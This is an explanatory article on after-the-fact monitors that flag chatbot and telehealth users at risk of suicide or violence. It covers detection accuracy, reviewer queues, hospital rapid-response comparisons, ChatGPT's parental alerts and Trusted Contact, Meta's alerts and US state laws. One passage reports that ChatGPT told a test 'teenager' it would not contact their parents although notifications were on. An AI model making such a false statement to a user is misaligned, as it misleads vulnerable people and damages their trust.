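# Designing after-the-fact conversation monitors whose alerts clinicians and responders act on

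## What is an asynchronous conversation monitor?

An asynchronous conversation monitor is an automated system that scans conversations after people send their messages and flags those whose writer may be at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence towards others, so that a person can follow up. When used with a chatbot, it does not delay replies. Some chatbot companies, online forums and telehealth services run such monitors.

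Operators use asynchronous monitors because there is more text than people can read in time. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, note that in 2020 the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline could respond to only about 30% of incoming chats and 56% of text messages. Their monitor, CMD-1, served a large American telehealth company whose patients sent their clinicians 102,471 messages in October 2022. About one message in 180 came from someone in crisis. Before CMD-1, patients waited more than nine hours on average for a response.

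### From the message to the responder

In an invented case, a woman who has spent the evening talking to a chatbot about her divorce writes at 23:10 that her daughters would be better off without her. The chatbot replies at once. The monitor checks new messages every thirty minutes, its *sampling interval*, and reads hers at 23:30. It computes a risk score above the *escalation threshold*, the score at which the operator wants something to happen, so it puts a *flag* on the conversation and adds the flag to a queue. A *reviewer* opens it at 23:50, reads back through the evening's messages, and decides at 23:55 that the danger is real. An *alert* goes to a *responder*, someone who can act for the user. The responder, a crisis worker on night duty, phones her at 00:10.

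The *latency* is the time from the message to the responder's first action, in this case a telephone call to her, which she may not answer. It was one hour here: twenty minutes waiting for the monitor's next run, twenty in the queue, five for the reviewer's reading, and fifteen between the alert and the call.

Monitoring can fail at the first step, because people in danger do not always use words that a monitor can recognise. CMD-1 first checks each message against a list of crisis terms, then passes the matches to a simple statistical model. Four of the crisis messages it missed did not match the list, which lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive". *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case from Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. One user had devised a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and degrees of danger, and Ash's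 safety classifier did not flag later messages written only in that code. The chatbot itself recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

Flags can also arrive faster than reviewers can read them. Stamatis and colleagues had an AI model label 10,000 Ash conversations from September 2025, four times each. They sent psychologists the conversations that the model had marked at least once and the live classifier had missed. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could handle, so for the next 10,000 conversations the researchers required three marks out of four. No user was waiting for help in this research audit, but in a live service with a fixed number of reviewers, too many flags delay the response to everyone in the queue.

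Even when detection works, responders may never hear of a flag, because the person who receives it may decide not to pass it on. In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection systems identified the ChatGPT account of a person who, eight months later, killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because the activity did not meet its threshold for referral, as Turki (2026) recounts in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the killings.

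The last step, contacting the user, fails when the responder is busy, has no telephone number for the user, or calls and gets no answer. Published timings often leave this step out. With CMD-1, the daily median time from a patient's message to a post in the crisis team's Slack channel was 8 to 11 minutes, and a specialist triaged the post within about another minute, so the automated system accounted for nearly all of the measured delay. The measurements ended at triage and do not show when anyone spoke to the patient.

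### Safeguards that act inside the conversation

Many services also have a faster and simpler safeguard. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a small AI model over active conversations. When the model detects possible suicidal thoughts, the user sees a banner with ways to call a helpline or chat with a trained professional. Ash has a similar banner. These banners need no reviewer or responder, and users decide whether to act on them.

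People who are prompted to use a crisis service often don't. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) tested an automated prompt in a smartphone app with 74 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Over two weeks the prompt appeared 221 times to 36 of them, and they opened and answered it 87% of the time. None reported using a crisis service afterwards. Their most common reasons were that they believed the service would not help, wanted to handle things alone, or thought it would take too much time or effort. The threshold for the prompt was low, at any rating above 1 on a 0-to-10 scale of suicidal intent, so many prompts probably reached people who were in no acute danger. This makes the result weaker evidence against such prompts than it first appears.

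The Dutch suicide prevention helpline offers an anonymous self-test on its website. About 70% of those who take it score as having severe suicidal thoughts, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited test-takers who had severe thoughts and little inclination to make contact, and gave them a direct link to the helpline. About a third of those who finished the trial used it, whether or not they had first read a message tailored to their reasons for hesitating. An earlier trial of the kind of prompt that Coppersmith and colleagues adapted found a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. Prompts can work, but they still rely on a person who may be reluctant to make contact, whereas an asynchronous monitor gives that step to someone else.

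### What an operator gains and loses by waiting

An asynchronous monitor can use a cheap model. CMD-1's builders set it to flag any message with an estimated 1% or greater chance of being a crisis. This low threshold was workable because a specialist read every flagged message before anyone contacted a patient, so a false alarm took only a moment of the specialist's time. The monitor can also run in batches when computing is cheap, or on a sample of conversations, because no user is waiting for its result.

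An asynchronous monitor can also use the context of a whole conversation. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a risk detector on simulated conversations that five psychologists had labelled. It caught 92% of the conversations that contained risk but only 57% of the individual user messages that did. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about where risk begins. When more than one psychologist judged a conversation unsafe, they placed the onset more than one turn apart in a quarter of cases. Judging whole conversations also produced a higher rate of false alarms, as the detector correctly cleared 96% of safe messages but only 85% of safe conversations. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, the company behind the system, and risk may be easier to detect in simulated patients than in real ones.

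An asynchronous monitor can also use the messages that came after the worrying one, which a live safeguard cannot. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a dataset of 13,312 Chinese group-chat segments labeled for suicide risk, includes the messages before and after each suspicious message, because the same words can mean different things in different contexts.

A human reviewer can then tell a figure of speech from a plan, and an old episode from a present one. Areias and colleagues gave part of this work to a second, slower AI model that checks the first one's flags, but operators tend to want a person to look when a mistake would bring a stranger into someone's private life. At OpenAI, for instance, trained staff review each case before ChatGPT notifies a contact the user has chosen, and the company aims to complete the review in under an hour.

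All of this takes time, whereas a banner can appear while the user is still typing. In the invented case, the telephone rang an hour after the message. A monitor that waited for the conversation to end so that it had the full context would have started even later. An operator can run both kinds of safeguard, so that the user sees a banner for some of the time before a responder acts.

### Counting right and wrong flags

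The audit of Ash included a random sample of 600 conversations, which clinicians read without knowing what the AI model had marked. Counting a conversation as flagged when the model had marked it in at least three of four runs, Stamatis and colleagues found:

| | Clinicians found risk | Clinicians found no risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

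The *base rate* is the share of all conversations that involve risk (here, 6 of 600, or 1%). *Sensitivity* is the share of at-risk conversations that the monitor flags (6 of 6, or 100%). *Specificity* is the share of conversations without risk that it does not flag (589 of 594, or 99.2%). *Positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are correct (6 of 11, or 55%).

Reviewers feel the positive predictive value most directly, and it depends heavily on the base rate:

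positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If the same monitor ran on a general-purpose chatbot where one conversation in 1,000 involved risk, it would correctly flag 10 out of 10,000 conversations and wrongly flag about 84. Only about 11% of its flags would be correct.

The sensitivity estimate rests on only six cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 54% to 100%. "Risk" here means that clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in the text. They did not know what the user went on to do, so the table measures the monitor's agreement with expert readers and cannot show how well it predicts an attempt.

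### Why hospitals are the natural comparison

Hospitals have worked on a similar problem for decades. Patients on general wards can get worse over hours before anyone reacts, and in 1989 Liverpool Hospital in Sydney introduced the first medical emergency team to come to them. Most hospitals now call such a group a *rapid response team*. Difonzo (2019), in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, describes a system with two parts. The detecting part, or *afferent limb*, is where ward staff monitor the patient, recognise the deterioration and call for help. The responding part, or *efferent limb*, is the team that comes to the bedside and treats the patient. In a chat service, the monitor, the queue and the reviewer make up the afferent limb, and the responder is the efferent limb.

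The tools are similar too. Wards use *early warning scores*, which estimate a patient's risk of sudden worsening from vital signs and records. The British National Early Warning Score runs from 0, when all signs are normal, to 20. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* (Holmes, Williams and colleagues, 2024) studied a hospital where a score of 6 triggered a call to a practitioner with critical care skills. Staff there took acutely ill patients' vital signs at least twice a day, and usually four times, so wards also have a sampling interval.

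Hospital early warning scores also produce false alarms. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) examined 362,926 hospital stays, of which 4.6% ended in a death on the ward or included a transfer from the ward to intensive care. When the National Early Warning Score was 5 or more, one of these events followed within 24 hours only 9.5% of the time. Some false alarms have harmless causes. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Pulick, Carey and colleagues, 2026) mentions a heart rate that jumps because a patient has got out of bed. Similarly, a conversation monitor might flag a user who says they are "dying" of embarrassment.

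Hospital experience shows that detection achieves little on its own. In the studies that Difonzo reviewed, staff called the team late or not at all for between 21% and 57% of patients whose records already met the criteria for a call. One study compared ordinary wards with wards that had automated monitoring. The automated wards had more complete records of vital signs (96% against 74%), but their staff failed to call the team more often (81% against 53%). Better records did not by themselves get staff to call, though some of the difference in failures may be an artefact. A failure counts only if the chart shows that the patient met the criteria, and fuller charts show this more often.

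The response can fail as well. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system* reports that staff at a Nigerian teaching hospital called the new team 95 times in seven months, and nobody came on 11 of those occasions. The absent clinicians said they had been busy with other duties. Even when responders come, the patient may not get the right treatment. Pulick and colleagues point out that identifying a patient is necessary for starting treatment but does not ensure that the treatment is right, particularly when a score signals general danger without giving a cause. Likewise, a reviewer's alert about a chat user does not ensure that the user gets the right help.

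### Where a chat differs from a ward

Hospital responders know which bed a ward patient is in and can usually get there within minutes. Among the 3,841 patients in *Outcomes and predictors of in-hospital mortality*, all of whom went on to intensive or step-down care, the median time from the call to the team's arrival was three minutes. A chatbot user can be harder to reach, because they may be in another country and using an invented name. Experts on studies that track suicidal thoughts by smartphone largely agree that researchers should contact a participant who reports high risk, but Coppersmith and colleagues note that these experts make an exception for anonymous studies, where researchers don't know whom to call.

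Ward staff can also observe the patient directly. A colleague's worry about the patient was one of the reasons for 64% of those calls and the only reason for 22%. A nurse who doubts a score can go and look at the patient, but a reviewer has only the text.

Chatbot users can choose what to write, whereas hospital patients can't lower a fever to avoid a visit from the doctor. Coppersmith and colleagues warn that people who expect an unwanted intervention may under-report their suicidal thoughts or stop answering, although the evidence that this happens is mixed. Monitoring may therefore weaken the signal it depends on. Hospital patients have also come for care and expect to be observed, while someone who opened a chatbot for help with a cover letter may never have asked to be observed.

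Hospitals also have the advantage of recording outcomes, including deaths and transfers to intensive care. Edelson and colleagues used these records to calculate that a National Early Warning Score of 5 typically came 31 hours before such an event. A chatbot company rarely learns what happened after the user logged off, so it cannot easily work out how much warning its flags give. The company does have a full written record of the conversation, whereas ward staff often leave vital signs out of the chart.

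These differences are smaller for some services than for others. CMD-1's patients were under treatment, and each post to the crisis team included a link to the patient's medical record, so a specialist knew whom to contact. The Dutch trial collected no names or IP addresses, to keep its participants anonymous, so a responder would not have known whom to contact even if a flag was accurate.

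## Who is told when a chatbot flags someone today?

When ChatGPT or Meta AI flags a user for suicide risk, it alerts someone the user knows only if the two people set up a connection beforehand. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, and an adult ChatGPT user can name a friend or relative. Most other users get a suggestion to call a helpline.

Even these connections are new. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT referred users who wrote about suicide to professional help and 988, the US crisis line. LAist noted at the time that OpenAI did not report self-harm to the police, "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reports that the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their son explore methods. OpenAI released alerts to parents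 the following month.

### Alerts to parents on ChatGPT

Linking a parent's ChatGPT account to a teenager's turns on safety notifications for the parent. Either can send the invitation to link, and the other must accept it. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, automated systems look for prompts that suggest serious self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers then checks for signs of acute distress. If the reviewers find them, the parent gets a text message, email or push notification that names the type of concern and links to helplines and advice. The parent cannot read the conversation.

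OpenAI also notifies parents if it bans a linked account over conversations about violence. It added notices about eating disorders in August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions for users aged 13 to 17.

In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI reasoned that alerting a parent unnecessarily was better than staying silent. It was also working out when to call emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

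Either the parent or the teenager can remove the link at any time, but the parent receives a notice if the teenager does.

### Trusted Contact for adults

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began offering adults a similar arrangement, Trusted Contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the current help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe these steps:

1. The user chooses one adult in ChatGPT's settings and enters that person's email address and, preferably, a phone number.
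2. The chosen person has a week to accept. The feature does nothing until they do.
3. An automated monitor looks for conversations in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger.
4. If the monitor flags a conversation, the user sees a message saying that ChatGPT may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with them first and suggests ways to begin.
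5. Trained reviewers assess the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the app. It says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It includes no part of the conversation.

At launch OpenAI described the trigger as self-harm, whereas the help page now refers only to suicide.

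OpenAI says that no reviewer will receive the conversation unless the user has first seen the message in step 4. Some users may then call their friend themselves, which would be faster than any notice. Others may choose their words more carefully next time, the kind of under-reporting that Coppersmith and colleagues warned about.

The one-hour target doesn't include the time a contact takes to see the notice. Suppose the woman in the earlier invented case had named her sister as her contact, and the monitor flagged her message at 23:30. Reviewers who met the target would notify the sister by 00:30, but if her phone was on silent, she might not see the notice until 07:00, nearly eight hours after the message. OpenAI tells users that a contact may not be available right away and that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service.

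The reviewer who has read the conversation does not speak to the user. That is left to the trusted contact, who has not read it and so has to assess the danger from scratch. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts and to call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate. If they can't reach the user, it suggests trying another way or asking someone else to check. CMD-1's crisis specialists, by contrast, could open the patient's medical record.

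By relying on friends, a company can offer human contact to far more people than it could employ staff to call. OpenAI has reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts this at more than 1.35 million people, assuming 900 million users. To open one conversation for each of them that week, reviewers would have to open about 134 a minute, day and night.

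### Who has a trusted contact?

OpenAI has not said how many people have set one up, though a spokesperson told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption". Rhitu Chatterjee, who reported NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), had never seen ChatGPT mention the feature, and neither had an editor or several other users. A colleague who opened a new account was not told about it either. When asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested that the person asking was thinking of another app.

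Trusted Contact did not work in voice mode, though OpenAI said it was working on this. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone types about suicidal thoughts and severe distress. That is a difficult time to set one up, since the friend still has to accept an invitation. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist, found the steps simple but told NPR that they might be harder for someone who is very upset to follow. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

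Better publicity would not reach everyone. Whiteside's organisation ran focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, and the participants liked the idea of choosing someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But the participants were already in peer support groups. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone, because people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others.

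Sophie Rottenberg confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT for months while hiding them from her parents, her best friend and her therapist, NPR reported in August 2026. She died in February 2025, before Trusted Contact existed. The feature could have helped only if she had been willing to name someone, perhaps one of the people she was hiding her thoughts from.

### Do the alerts to parents arrive?

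Outsiders have tested the parental alerts by posing as teenagers. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write prompts in a child's voice and refined them automatically. People then entered the prompts into ChatGPT through a test child account while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox. Prompts about physical harm, pornography and health sometimes produced alerts, and those about physical harm produced the most. The other four categories (privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware) produced none.

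The lack of alerts in four categories is weak evidence of failure, since OpenAI had not promised to tell parents about fraud or malware. The alerts about pornography are harder to explain, because OpenAI does not list it as a trigger. The researchers could not see inside the system, so they could not tell whether a missing alert came from company policy, a high threshold or an email problem. Suicide was not a separate category, so the study does not show whether parents would be alerted to a suicide risk, which is what matters most to them.

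The few published timings range from minutes to more than a day. When the parental controls launched, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that alerts would probably come hours after a flag. Ersoz and colleagues give two faster examples, in which one alert arrived four minutes after a tester asked about making a large firecracker and another arrived twelve minutes after a question about antidepressants. Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that reviews technology for families, found that alerts about suicide or self-harm "frequently arrived over 24 hours later".

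The group's Youth AI Safety Institute ran a larger test between July and September 2026. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), lists only four alerts from weeks of crisis testing. On a test account for a 13-year-old, one alert arrived three hours after the first message that indicated a crisis, and another arrived three days after it. On another account, after ChatGPT for Teens launched, two alerts arrived within an hour of testing on the relevant topics. Four alerts are too few to estimate a typical delay, but they show that a parent can wait for days.

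In a separate experiment, the Institute tested how much a teenager had to say before a parent received an alert. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent account. They played four teenagers whose crises involved suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, even though every conversation was explicit about the crisis from early on and one "teenager" repeatedly asked for a plan to end her life.

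OpenAI objected, telling the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It has since added this to a help page. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's view that much of the testing took place before linking had finished. The Institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusions.

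The Institute does not say how many accounts had been linked for more than three hours. The lack of alerts from them is serious evidence against the system if there were several, but proves little if there was only one. Either way, a three-hour delay that parents had not been told about is a flaw, because a parent may link accounts out of worry about that very evening.

The Institute also infers that alerts depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations rather than the severity of a single message. The evidence for this is weak. The accounts that produced alerts did have a long history of such conversations, but they had also been in use for weeks, so their links had time to become active, and they had sent hundreds of prompts, any of which might have triggered an alert. A fairer test would link two sets of accounts for a week, give only one set a history of distress, and then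 send the same message from both.

Some of the Institute's other findings do not depend on this dispute. The two alerts from the later account did not give the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether the danger was minutes or days old. No further alerts came when the account went on discussing suicide and eating disorders. On another linked account, ChatGPT told the supposed teenager that it would not contact their parents, although parental notifications were on. A real teenager who later learned that this was false might not confide in it again.

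Faster alerts are possible. When the Institute's testers made similar disclosures to AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent or guardian received a phone call within 15 minutes. A call is also harder to miss than an email. But those services are smaller and more specialised than ChatGPT, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI could do the same for all its users.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing its own figures. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked accounts, how long notifications took to reach parents and how often the system failed to send one.

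### What other companies do

In July 2026, Meta began sending similar alerts to parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager's conversations with Meta AI suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a dedicated AI system flags the conversations and a person reviews each one before an alert goes out. Meta says it will do this review while it improves detection, so the review may not be permanent. If the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta alerts the parent. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to extend them worldwide by the end of 2026.

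Meta also notifies supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searches Instagram within a short time for terms related to suicide or self-harm. These alerts became available worldwide in August 2026, according to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). Repeated searches are a cruder signal than a conversation, since a student writing an essay might make them too.

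Meta's scheme has no equivalent of a trusted contact for adults, but the company is building a way to contact emergency services when anyone's conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. The new system would reach people who have not named a trusted contact, but it would send strangers to their door.

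Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) noted that Anthropic's Claude was for adults only. Claude's crisis banner offers help to the user and does not alert anyone else. Google's Gemini had teen accounts with parental supervision. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, introduced parental controls in March 2025. Parental controls do not necessarily include crisis alerts, so a parent may be able to limit what a teenager does without learning that the teenager is in danger.

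| | Trigger | Reviewer | Recipient | Promised delay | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT parental alerts | Serious self-harm concern, eating disorder, or a ban over violence | Trained staff | Linked parent | Target of one hour, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute | Type of concern, with links to support where relevant |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | Serious concern about suicide | Trained staff | One adult chosen by the user | Review in under an hour, as a target | General reason and a request to check in |
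| Meta AI parental alerts | Signs of suicide or self-harm risk | A person checks every flag | Supervising parent | None given | Warning of possible risk, with expert advice |
| Claude crisis banner | Possible suicidal thoughts | None | The user | Appears during the conversation | Ways to reach a helpline or trained professional |

### What US state laws require

State laws mostly concern what the user sees. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, written for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson counts nearly a dozen states with recent laws on "companion chatbots". These laws require operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and connecting users to a crisis service such as 988. State attorneys general usually enforce the laws, and in California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington people can also sue.

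None of the laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation, and operators must also decide when a user's words count as suicidal. Several states require "evidence-based methods" for this, but Hanson knows of no highly accurate, widely validated method that works at scale outside clinical settings. In one test, a user wondered about death without mentioning a method or time, and the chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

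Most of the laws also require operators to publish or report total numbers of referrals. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, including how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year.

These totals will be hard to interpret. A company may report fewer referrals because it misses many people in danger or because its users are seldom in danger. Unnecessary referrals also raise the total. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though the institute's clinicians judged that none of the prompts needed them. Yet on prompts about suicide and self-harm that did call for help, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77% after ChatGPT for Teens launched.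 OpenAI disputes the institute's broader conclusion, saying its own data show that more hotline messages reached users under 18 over the period. Both could be true, because a rising total can include more referrals for people who don't need them and fewer for people who do.

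## How well can a cheap monitor pick out people at risk?

Cheap monitors catch most conversations in which people write openly about suicide, but people who only hint at suicidal thoughts or use coded language are harder to find. So few conversations on a general-purpose chatbot involve risk that even an accurate monitor can raise more false flags than true ones.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a monitor scans a million conversations, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, involve someone at risk. The 0.15% is OpenAI's weekly figure for ChatGPT users. The share of conversations is probably smaller, because the same users also talk to ChatGPT about unrelated things.

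With 95% sensitivity, the monitor correctly flags 1,425 of the 1,500. With 99% specificity, it wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 conversations. Only 12% of its flags are right. The table shows how that changes with the monitor and the service:

| Conversations at risk | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
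| 0.15% | 95% | 99% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 100% | 99% | 1,500 | 9,985 | 13% |
| 0.15% | 95% | 99.9% | 1,425 | about 1,000 | 59% |
| 1% | 95% | 99% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

Cutting false alarms by 90% would greatly change the mix of true and false flags that reviewers see, while catching every at-risk conversation would barely change it. The last row uses the base rate from the Ash sample.

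Predicting who will die by suicide is much harder than recognising risk in a text, because deaths are far rarer than suicidal thoughts. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a review of 17 machine-learning models for predicting suicide. Most ranked people by risk fairly well, but for most, no more than 1% of the people they flagged later died by suicide. For established clinical questionnaires, the pooled positive predictive value was as low as 5.5%.

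### Word filters, small classifiers and probes

A word filter, such as CMD-1's list of crisis terms, is the cheapest monitor because it needs almost no computing. A reviewer can also see exactly why it flagged a message. Fierce Healthcare's *AI in action* describes a filter that NeuroFlow, a behavioural health company, ran over its users' journal entries. Among 425 people whom the filter had flagged for suicidal thoughts, 58% might otherwise have gone unnoticed because they had skipped a routine depression questionnaire or not reported such thoughts on it. Everyone in the study had been flagged, so the study could not measure how many people the filter missed.

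A small classifier can catch phrases that nobody thought to list. Software converts each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A simple statistical model then learns from labelled examples which embeddings tend to go with risk. "I'm tired of being alive" and "can't face another day" have no words in common, but their embeddings should be similar. This method costs more than a word filter but much less than running a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on every message.

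Small models still make many mistakes. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* tested a neural network on text conversations between anonymous clients and counsellors at SafeUT, a crisis service. It wrongly flagged 7% of the lower-risk conversations and missed 38% of the higher-risk ones. The researchers reread the errors and found signs of higher risk in many of the false alarms, so some of the labels may have been wrong.

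A *probe* works on the chatbot's own internal calculations. As a language model processes a conversation, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. In its simplest form, a probe averages each activation over the conversation and combines the averages into one score:

risk score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are the averaged activations, the w's and b are numbers the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ is a function that maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The chatbot has already computed the activations to reply, so the probe adds very little computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their probes need about a millionth of the computing that a language model needs to read the text afresh.

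Probes can be surprisingly good for their size. In a preliminary comparison in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a probe with 5,377 learned numbers recognised harmful prompts better than several commercial language models, which may have billions each. McKenzie and colleagues tested how well probes and language models detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences. Their six test sets included medical and mental health texts. When each monitor was set to wrongly flag 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%.

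Neither figure is good enough for a monitor that acts alone, and the test was easier than real use. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the texts, and the researchers removed those it marked as ambiguous. Single words could also mislead the probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". An operator also needs access to the chatbot's activations, which a company that rents its model from another firm may not have.

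### Letting a large model check the cheap one's flags

A cascade avoids some of these weaknesses. A monitor that uses little computing power scans everything and passes anything doubtful to a large language model, which judges only those cases. The first stage can be oversensitive because its false alarms use computing time but don't reach a reviewer.

Suppose that, in the same million conversations, the first stage catches 98% of those at risk and passes on 5% of the rest. The large model then reads only 51,395 conversations, about one in twenty. If it confirms 95% of the true cases it reads and clears 98% of the false ones, reviewers get about 1,397 true flags and 999 false ones, so 58% of the flags are right.

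Those rates are invented, and 98% is a generous assumption. The safe conversations that the first stage wrongly flags tend to be hard to classify, such as those containing song lyrics or dark jokes, and the second stage may wrongly flag them too. A cascade also cannot catch anyone the first stage misses.

The savings depend on how many texts the first stage passes on. McKenzie and colleagues sent a language model only the 40% of texts their probe was least certain about, and matched the accuracy of using it on every text. Across their experiments, cascades typically cut the cost by half to two-thirds. Half of their test texts were high-stakes, so a service where risk is rare might pass on far fewer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work on detecting misuse in which a cascade kept most of the language model's performance and cost little more than the probe.

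The second stage does not need one of the largest models. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a specialised model that caught 92% of crises, and its errors tended to be false alarms. The model runs entirely on the operator's own machines, so the operator does not have to send intimate conversations to another company.

### Monitors that read several turns

Most of the monitors described so far can score one message at a time. The detector that Areias and colleagues built for Sword Health is a cascade whose first stage reads each new message together with everything before it. On two public collections of single messages and posts, the detector caught 88% of those that involved risk. It cleared 98% of the safe ones in the first collection and 94% in the second.

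The monitor caught 92% of the simulated conversations that contained risk. Areias and colleagues found no significant drop in its accuracy as these conversations grew longer, but only 47 of the 400 had 19 or more turns. Other researchers, using real psychotherapy transcripts, have found that language models get worse at detecting suicidal thoughts later in a conversation, while clinicians do not.

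The detector often raised its first flag at the same message as the psychologists, but in about a third of the risky conversations it did so at least one turn later. An extra turn matters when a chatbot is about to reply, but much less for an asynchronous monitor, where the flag may wait twenty minutes in a queue. All the detector's false alarms on safe conversations were for violence towards others, not self-harm.

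Another system, the Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application (ASTRA), uses GPT-5-Chat to check each conversation after it ends for eight kinds of problem. Four concern the user, and the other four concern the AI therapist, such as flirting or responding badly to talk of self-harm. Szoke (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested it on 100 invented therapy conversations written by three clinicians, who were asked to make about half of the risk behaviours subtle, for example by having a user call life pointless.

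ASTRA found every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm and raised no false alarms about it. It caught 94% of conversations in which the user thought about harming others, but only 74% of those in which the AI therapist handled self-harm badly. Across all eight categories, 22 of the 100 conversations contained at least one error.

ASTRA's perfect specificity on self-harm comes from a small test, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 95% to 100%. At the low end, it would wrongly flag almost 50,000 of the million conversations in the earlier example. Szoke warns that the results do not show ASTRA is ready for real use. Sending every conversation to a large model would also be expensive, so a system like this may make more sense as the second stage of a cascade.

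### What the Ash audit found

The audit of Ash used real conversations. Ash's live classifier is a cascade in which an embedding model flags messages that might show risk and a slower language model checks them. If the second model also classifies a message as showing risk, the user sees a banner with crisis resources. The chatbot can also offer such resources in its replies.

Stamatis and colleagues wanted to know how often both safeguards failed. The table covers the conversations that their auditing model flagged, using the looser rule for the first batch and the tighter rule for the second.

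| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations audited | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Marks needed, out of four | 1 | 3 | |
| Conversations with enough marks | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, caught by the live classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Missed by it and sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians found no risk | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Clinicians confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
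| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

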